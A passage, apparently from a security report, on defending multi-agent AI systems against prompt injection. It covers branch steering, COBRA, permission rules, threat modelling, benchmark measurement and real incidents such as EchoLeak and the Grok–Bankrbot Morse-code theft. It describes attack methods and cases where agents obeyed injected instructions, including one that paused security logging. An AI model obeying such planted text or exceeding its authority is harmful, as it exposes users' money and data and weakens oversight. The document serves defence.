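CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, which staff can read easily. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python lets a variable's type change while a program runs and lets errors change which code runs next. Both features make it harder to prove in advance where information can flow.

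### When the next step depends on a screen

A planner can easily write the steps for a few text tools in advance. This is harder if the payments agent works through the bank's website, because the next click depends on whether the page shows a login form, a cookie notice or an error, and the privileged model must not see the page.

Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with a branch for every situation it could foresee. A separate model received the screenshots, found buttons and answered narrow questions, such as whether a cookie notice was visible. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches in programs for AgentDojo's text tools.

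The paper reports that this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defence, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Counting only the first attempt, the figure was 28%. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Fides, a similar design that calls the planner again at every step without showing it the outside text, used 29.6 times as many.

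An attacker can't add a branch to the program but may be able to choose which one runs. Suppose the program pays an invoice if the screen shows that a manager has approved it, and otherwise waits. A forged approval stamp on the scan could make the image model report approval, and the image would contain no instruction for a filter to find. Labelling the whole screenshot with its source also helps little, because the bank's text and a stranger's advertisement may appear in the same image.

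Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a defence that fixes limits for each branch before the agent receives any outside content. In the invoice system, the payment branch could allow only requests that go to the bank's payment address and contain the account number from the supplier register. COBRA checks the request that leaves the browser because the position of a click doesn't reveal what the click does.

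The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks for these attacks. In the cases suitable for ordinary agents, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against a dual-model agent without branch limits. None of the 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. This is strong evidence that the enforcement works, but weaker evidence that the planner chooses the right limits. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when an action violates the limits in force, so it could miss a harmful action that the limits wrongly allowed. The attackers also couldn't see the plan or adapt to it.

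COBRA completed 97% as many harmless tasks in this benchmark as the dual-model agent did, but that comparison doesn't include the performance the dual-model agent had already lost relative to an ordinary agent. On a separate set of 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts in each case, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The protected version cost about $0.63 per task. Using GPT-5 to plan and a small open model to interpret the screen cost $0.33 per task and completed 36.8%, so most companies would probably prefer that combination.

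### Permissions enforced outside the model

Rules enforced by ordinary software can still work when every model in the system has been deceived. In the LangGraph experiment described earlier, a separate policy stopped every unsafe action after the reviewing agent had failed. How well these rules protect a system depends on how precisely they describe the permitted action.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested this with 19 attacks that sent web requests the user hadn't asked for. When the software restricted only which sites the agent could contact, it stopped the five attacks that used another site, but the other 14 succeeded. When it also had a list of each site's functions, it stopped all 19. In one case, the user wanted to comment on a software project and the attack tried to add an access key to another project on the same site, so a rule that named only the site couldn't block the attack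 without also blocking the comment.

Few sites publish such lists. The researchers' program compiles them automatically, and its lists contained every necessary function for 18 of 25 website tasks. Somebody still has to review the lists and update them when a site changes, so precise rules take staff time for as long as the company uses them.

Rules on tool calls have a similar limit. In tests on 1,223 cases from MCPTox, COBRA blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed which tool the agent called or what data it sent. In the other 13, the call looked exactly like a legitimate one and the harm happened inside the server. The agent completed 79% of its tasks under attack, compared with 100% without enforcement, mainly because the planner often failed to write a workable plan.

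A rule also can't check a value that never leaves the browser, such as the displayed price when a checkout request contains only product numbers. Free text is even harder for rules to check, and delegation tokens have the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a related limit of sandboxes, which restrict a whole program's access to the system. If the program may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

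### Fourteen attack routes and four controls

Multi-agent systems can also check what passes between agents. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four controls on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents:

- signed messages with a record of their origin
- a filter at every agent's input and output
- separate tool permissions for each agent's role
- a monitor for unusual communication, such as a message to an unexpected recipient

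The researchers identified 14 attack routes and wrote 50 attacks for each. They ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three models' success rates for each route. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role. The baseline system's only protection was instructions in the agents' prompts.

| Where the attack enters | Routes | Baseline | With all four controls |
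|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

The overall figure of 4.2% doesn't match the rows above it. Every route had the same number of attacks, so the average should be about 3.2%. Some of the rows are puzzling too. Four routes with 50 attacks each make 200 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 200 gives 1.2%. The paper mentions no repeated runs that would explain this. The reduction is still large, but the decimals deserve little weight.

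Paul and Nandy rewrote failed attacks until they got past the baseline's prompt instructions, then used the same 50 attacks per route to test the controls. The attacks were therefore never adapted to the defended system, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. Given what happened to the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the filters' share of the improvement is the most likely to shrink.

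The result for signed messages is also hard to explain. Signing and origin records together reduced the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, but a deceived agent can put a valid signature on a harmful message, as the invoice example showed. The origin records may account for most of the reduction, since a receiving agent could use them to distrust anything that began in an outside document. The study didn't test the two defences separately.

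Tool permissions have a clearer mechanism, since an agent without access to a tool can't call it, whatever its messages contain. Paul and Nandy report that permissions stopped every attempt in their tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. But permissions alone did nothing against attacks through messages, because they don't stop an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use.

The controls added about 225 milliseconds to a 15-message job, or 4.7% of its normal duration. False alarms may be a bigger drawback, because the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of such jobs would contain at least one false alarm.

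The study covered only text and used models from 2024. Its results support using several controls together, but attacks on a current system could succeed at very different rates, with or without those controls.

Other designs assign the checking to an agent. Jing and colleagues describe systems in which dedicated agents inspect or challenge other agents' output. They also describe AgentSafe, which limits the data agents can share. A checking agent can make judgements about meaning that fixed rules can't, but it is also a language model, and the text it inspects may be written to manipulate it. It is safer if it can block actions but not authorise them, though an attacker could still use it to block legitimate payments.

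### Asking a person

A person can notice things that no rule covers, such as a supplier who suddenly wants to use a bank in another country. But people stop reading carefully when they see many similar requests. If the system asks a clerk to approve 500 payments a month and each takes 30 seconds, the clerk spends more than four hours checking requests that are nearly all harmless. The clerk will probably start approving them by habit, and an attacker can encourage this by triggering a series of harmless requests before the malicious one.

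The company should therefore ask only about actions that are rare and hard to reverse. For example, it should ask about a first payment to a new account, but may not need to ask about a routine payment to an account on file. Asking fewer questions also reduces delay, since an agent that waits overnight for an answer saves little time.

The clerk also has to see what will actually happen. If a deceived agent writes the approval request, its description of the payment will contain the same error. For example, it might name the supplier's current account without mentioning that the account changed that morning. Ordinary software should instead display the exact values in the payment request, the previous account number and the source of the new one. It should also tie the approval to those values so that an agent can't change the account after the clerk has agreed.

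Approving a plan in advance seems to avoid some of these problems, because no outside material has influenced the plan yet. Foerster and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their design. A payment rule might be short enough for a clerk to check, but few clerks could review a program with 213 lines and 40 branches. If the company uses a plan repeatedly, someone with technical training could review it once for many jobs.

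COBRA narrows the question to critical values that the plan needs but that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied. The system asks the user for these values before reading any outside content, so the attacker's text can't influence the question. For a new supplier, it might ask the clerk for the account number, but the clerk may still copy that number from the forged invoice.

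## Threat modelling, testing and evidence from real attacks

Threat modelling is the usual way for a company to decide where to place defences for its agents. A security team lists what attackers could put into the system and what harm the system could cause, finds the routes that connect the two, and chooses a check for each route.

### Modelling the invoice system

The team first lists every input with its modality, every agent, every store and every permission. Some inputs are easy to overlook, such as tool descriptions, Agent Cards and the pages of the bank's website.

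For each input, the team records who controls it and what that party may decide. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes participants, whose content the task needs, from bystanders, whose content the agent only comes across. A supplier is a participant and may set the amount on its own bill, so under the paper's rule an inflated bill is ordinary dishonesty rather than prompt injection. A bill that claims to have the company's approval is prompt injection, because a supplier can't grant that approval. The sender of an unrelated email in the same inbox is a bystander and has no say in the payment.

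This affects which check to use. Comparing the bill with the order catches an inflated amount, while a false approval calls for software that accepts approvals only from the company's own staff.

The team then draws a diagram with an arrow wherever one part's output can influence another part, and marks the arrows that cross a trust boundary. The team next traces every path from each untrusted input to each harmful action. Five untrusted inputs and three harmful actions give 15 pairs to examine. A pair is safe only if every path between the two includes at least one working check. Yang and colleagues warn that blocking one step does not protect a system if another path stays open. Paths through memory are especially easy to miss.

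Finally, the team gives each check an owner, who tests it and makes sure that it survives software updates.

| Input | What its source may decide | Where it goes | Worst action in reach | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned invoice (image and text) | Items and amount billed | Document agent, notes, orchestrator | Payment to a wrong account | Software takes account numbers only from the supplier register | Accounts payable |
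| Phone call (sound) | What the caller is asking for | Voice agent, notes, orchestrator | Change of bank details | Employee calls back on a number already on file | Supplier relations |
| Supplier notes (text) | Nothing | All four agents | Wrong payment weeks later | Each note carries its source, and no payment relies on notes alone | Data manager |
| Tool descriptions and results (text) | How to use that tool | Any agent connected to the tool | Bank details sent to the tool's operator | Staff review the first version and every change | IT security |
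| Bank website (screenshots) | What the page shows | Payments agent | Repeated or altered payment | Software checks the request that leaves the browser | Treasury |
| Clerk's request (text) | Which invoices to pay, up to a limit | Orchestrator | Payment above the limit | Delegation token | Finance director |

Each row also suggests a test. A tester can put an invented account number in a scan and trace how far it gets through the system, first with the check off and then with it on. *METAPI* automates much of this work. It takes an ordinary task that an agent has completed, identifies which pieces of outside content influenced which actions, and generates attacks for those places. Wang, Xiang and colleagues applied it to three existing benchmarks, and none of the defences they tested, including CaMeL and MELON, combined strong security with good performance on all three.

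### Published frameworks

A team can compare its own list of threats with published ones. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the foundation's general list of agent threats to multi-agent systems. It builds on MAESTRO, a framework that Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025 and that is unrelated to the test suite of the same name. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem.

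Layers make it easier to assign owners, because different staff usually run the models, the data and the servers. They help less with tracing an attack, which may cross several layers in one job. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, propose 17 more kinds of threat. They judge that the guide omits ten of these and partly covers seven. In one of the missing ten, a checking agent inherits permissions and starts carrying out tasks itself. In another, a security filter rewrites a message and drops a detail that the next agent needs. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt chose threats based on what is possible rather than what has happened, so the additions are useful for brainstorming but offer little help in setting priorities.

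Microsoft organises its taxonomy by kind of failure. The first version, from April 2025, relied largely on interviews and forecasts. The June 2026 update adds seven categories and draws on a year in which the company's red team attacked deployed agents to find their weaknesses.

| Addition | How it could appear in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An add-on contains hostile instructions in plain language |
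| Goal hijacking | The orchestrator works normally but puts one supplier's bills first |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent falsely claims to be the compliance checker |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | A web page contains text too small for a person to read |
| Session context contamination | An early document biases later decisions, though no single step looks wrong |
| MCP or plugin abuse | One tool's description changes how an agent uses another tool |
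| Capability or architecture disclosure | The voice agent tells a caller which requests need approval |

The red team most consistently got past human approval. It wore reviewers down with requests, exploited systems in which a model decides whether to ask for approval, and split harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless. Injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and the team often combined it with memory poisoning. Many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, which the team could often do by asking the system. Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "very high" and publishes no counts, so outsiders can't check the ranking, which may also reflect where the team looked hardest.

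Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 frameworks by scoring each against 193 threats in nine categories on a three-point scale. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and ranked first for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office ranked first for development and operation. The frameworks covered unpredictable agent behaviour and data leakage least well, with average scores of 1.231 and 1.340. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

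They also state that no framework covers most of any single category, which seems to contradict the 65.3%. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP would then have averaged about 1.96, just below the minimum of 2 that the study sets, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

The larger weakness is that the researchers scored the frameworks against their own list of threats. They used a generative model to produce about 1,700 candidates, which one certified professional checked in a first review. They also prompted the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented by NIST, the US standards agency, so a framework written for known risks was bound to score badly. The study can help a team find gaps in the frameworks, but its ranking is a poor basis for choosing between them.

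Nguyen and colleagues wrote their study in reply to a NIST request for information in 2026, when the agency was still collecting views. The NIST documents they discuss, a risk management framework and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cover AI in general, not agents specifically.

### Why success rates can't be ranked together

Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. Suppose testers send the invoice system 100 hostile scans. The document agent repeats the false claim in 60 cases, the orchestrator assigns the harmful task in 30, the payments agent attempts it in 10, and the supplier's record changes in 6. One study could report a success rate of 60% and another 6% for the same test.

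The stages multiply:

P(harm) = P(repeats) × P(assigns | repeats) × P(attempts | assigns) × P(changes | attempts),

or 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.6 ≈ 0.06. Publishing every stage shows where the system stopped most attacks, which the final 6% hides. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations of multi-agent security that calculated an attack success rate, with varying units and definitions of success. They recommend naming the unit, such as success per message or per run.

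The scoring method can change how models rank, even on the same runs. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 kinds of injection. They scored each run twice, with a language model as judge and with fixed checks for evidence such as stolen files or changed passwords. The average attack success rate was 19.6% by the judge and 15.4% by the checks, and the order of some models changed completely.

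| Model | Attack success by the judge | Attack success by fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks like the weakest of these four models by one measure and the strongest by the other. The judge agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss compromises. Sonnet's 3.2% is also misleading because its runs stopped early at a spending limit. Some attacks may have failed only because the agent never got far enough.

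The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own test program and repeated them in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Of these, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Part of this drop may be chance, because they had selected attacks that succeeded in a single run, and some would probably have failed if repeated in the original program.

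Results also depend on which cases are tested. To test defences, the researchers used a subset of tasks and attacks on which undefended agents failed 58.2% of the time. Instructions to ignore injected commands reduced this to 14.3%. Comparing that figure with the benchmark's overall rate of 19.6% would greatly underestimate the defence's effect.

A single index for many models can be misread in the same way. Clubic, a French technology site, reports on one from Lakera, a subsidiary of Check Point, which sends each of 128 models about 3,000 malicious prompts. The attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against the best model, Grok 4.7, and 62% against the worst. The 8.3% is a share of malicious prompts, not of all uses, so Adrien Merveille, Check Point's technical director for France, is wrong to compare it to the risk of getting into a car with an 8% chance of hitting a tree. The figure also combines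 broken instructions, revealed system prompts and leaked data, so it can't be compared with the 0% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in its browser test.

Comparisons are sound when one study keeps the tasks, attacks, software, budget and scoring the same and changes only the model or the defence.

### What tests of multi-agent systems leave out

Yang and colleagues reviewed 197 works and audited 44 evaluations from them. Twenty-one of these evaluations tested for failures that a single agent could also have, so they needed a single-agent comparison, but only six included one. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a team of agents without establishing that having a team mattered.

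Thirty-six evaluations, including some of the 21, studied failures that only a group can have, such as collusion. Only 12 of the 36 compared groups that differed in the relation under study. Much of the literature therefore can't support the claim that multi-agent systems create new exposures, even where the claim may be true.

In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the same agents took part throughout. The other two let a limited number of new agents join under one administrator. These conditions match the invoice system as long as the company runs every agent itself. Once the orchestrator uses an outside translation agent through A2A, the company needs to know how outside agents join, how trust in them changes and how to remove them. These evaluations provide little evidence on any of those questions.

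### Injections on the public web

Laboratory tests don't show whether anyone is attempting prompt injection in practice. Google looked for attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It searched for phrases known from these attacks, used its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place, and had people review the results. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection rather than attacks.

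The real injections included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. A smaller number tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways that Google thought unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count, so the growth could be from a very small base.

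For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387. Site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections in the archive, contributors such as people posting job adverts 17.6%, and ordinary users, through comments and other posts, 1.8%. Across all sources, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and the most common was only a request for random numbers.

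Most of these injections come from conflicts between websites and the programs that read them, and few are criminal. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised affected pages. They followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the format kept the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text removes clues about where a sentence came from.

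Both studies searched the same archive, Common Crawl, for known phrases, so they are not independent. Both would miss unfamiliar wording, instructions inside pictures, pages behind a login and all private email, such as a fraudulent invoice sent to one company.

Some attackers plant text to obtain money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes findings by the security company Forcepoint, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites suggested organised tools.

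SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* covers a report by the security company Zscaler on a site that offered a fake software library. The site used hidden text to instruct visiting agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models paid. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for that amount, so there is no confirmed victim.

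Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) uses the company's own monitoring data to show that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. They approached 1% in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long inputs are more typical of documents and web pages, so the rise is consistent with more indirect injection, but length is only a proxy. Detections also aren't confirmed attacks. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless inputs, false alarms would make up about half of a 1% detection rate. Check Point also sells protection against these attacks.

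### Demonstrations, flaws and victims

Reports of real attacks often group together events that support different conclusions. In a demonstration, researchers attack a system under controlled conditions. Check Point Research describes a demonstration in which a calendar invitation led Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to expose a user's saved passwords. This shows that the attack is possible, but it does not show that a criminal has used it.

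A disclosed flaw is a weakness in a product that people were already using. The best-known example is EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email, and the instructions would lead it to put private data into a web address. The user's browser would then load the address automatically, sending the data to the attacker without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had done so before customers were affected. François Deruty of the security company Sekoia told Clubic that defences have since adapted but the principle still holds. EchoLeak needed only one agent, so it is not evidence of a danger specific to teams of agents.

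Check Point Research found two flaws in Claude Code, both now fixed. In one, a settings file inside a project could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. In the other, an attacker could route a developer's session through a hostile server and capture access keys. Both attacks exploited the agent's automatic trust in project files and did not require manipulating the model.

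The clearest case with a victim involved two agents. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a hacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X. xAI's assistant Grok decoded it, and its public reply contained the decoded order for Bankrbot to transfer funds. Bankrbot, a cryptocurrency trading agent that had created a wallet for Grok's account, treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent out tokens worth about $200,000. The platform's developer said 80% had since been returned.

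The theft depended on the interaction between Grok and Bankrbot. Grok's reply would have been harmless if no agent had acted on it, and the hacker alone had no authority over Grok's wallet. Decoding the message also removed its disguise, much as summarising a scan removes the small print. An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers did not carry the rule over to the latest version. Someone assigned to maintain that check might have noticed it was missing.

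The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* reports losses of at least $170,000 from 14 wallets in May 2026, again through the link between Grok and Bankrbot. The platform promised full compensation. This appears to be a separate attack because the numbers differ, but the article also mentions Morse code and may combine details from the two events.

Merveille describes another case in Clubic. A company had agents search its security logs for signs of intrusion. Web requests include fields that accept free text, and attackers used one of these fields to tell an agent to stop recording traffic from a certain address for ten minutes. The agent complied, and a later message told it to resume. The case is weaker evidence than the Bankr thefts because the company is unnamed and the account comes from a firm that sells security products. Still, the mechanism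 is plausible. The company could have prevented the harm by not letting an agent that reads logs control what is recorded in them.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Passwords taken from Comet | The attack can work | A real attacker |
| Disclosed flaw | EchoLeak | A product in use was exposed | Evidence that attackers used it |
| Attempt | Fake library site | Someone tried | A confirmed victim |
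| Attack with a victim | Grok and Bankrbot | Someone lost money | How often this happens |

The Hugging Face incident also had a victim, but no outsider had planted instructions for the agents. None of these sources gives the number of agents exposed to attack, so the known losses can't be used to calculate a rate. Companies may also leave losses unreported, or never discover that an agent caused them.

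### Logs for an investigation

An ordinary log might show that the payments agent changed an account at 10:42, but an investigator also needs to find out why.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original scans and recordings, and the versions the model received | Whether resizing or transcription changed the content |
| Complete input to each model call, with model version and settings | What was in the agent's history when it acted |
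| Messages and memory entries, each linked to its source material | How a claim reached the agent that acted on it |
| Tool requests and results, including blocked requests | What the agent did and what it attempted |
| Permissions and delegation tokens in force | Whose authority the agent used |
| Approval requests as displayed, with the answers | What the clerk actually agreed to |
| Creation and removal of agents | Which agents may still hold copies |

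The links between records are as important as the records. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 kept full traces, but only one of these reported an explicit graph of how events depended on each other. A trace may show that one agent received a hostile message and another later made a payment, without showing whether the message led to the payment.

Yang and colleagues propose recording inputs, messages, memory operations and actions as points in a graph, with arrows for the flow of data, control and delegated authority. They add that a graph alone doesn't prove what caused an action, and that investigators should test a suspected cause by replaying the run. Because a model's output varies, one replay isn't enough. If the payment happens in 18 of 20 replays with the suspicious note and 1 of 20 without it, the note very probably caused the payment.

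Agents should not be able to edit or switch off the log, and any agent that helps search it should treat the log's text as untrusted. The log will contain bank details and private messages, so the company has to restrict who can read it. Deleting records quickly would protect privacy but could remove evidence that an investigation needs. If a note can stay in memory for a year, the company needs to keep the record of where that note came from for at least as long.
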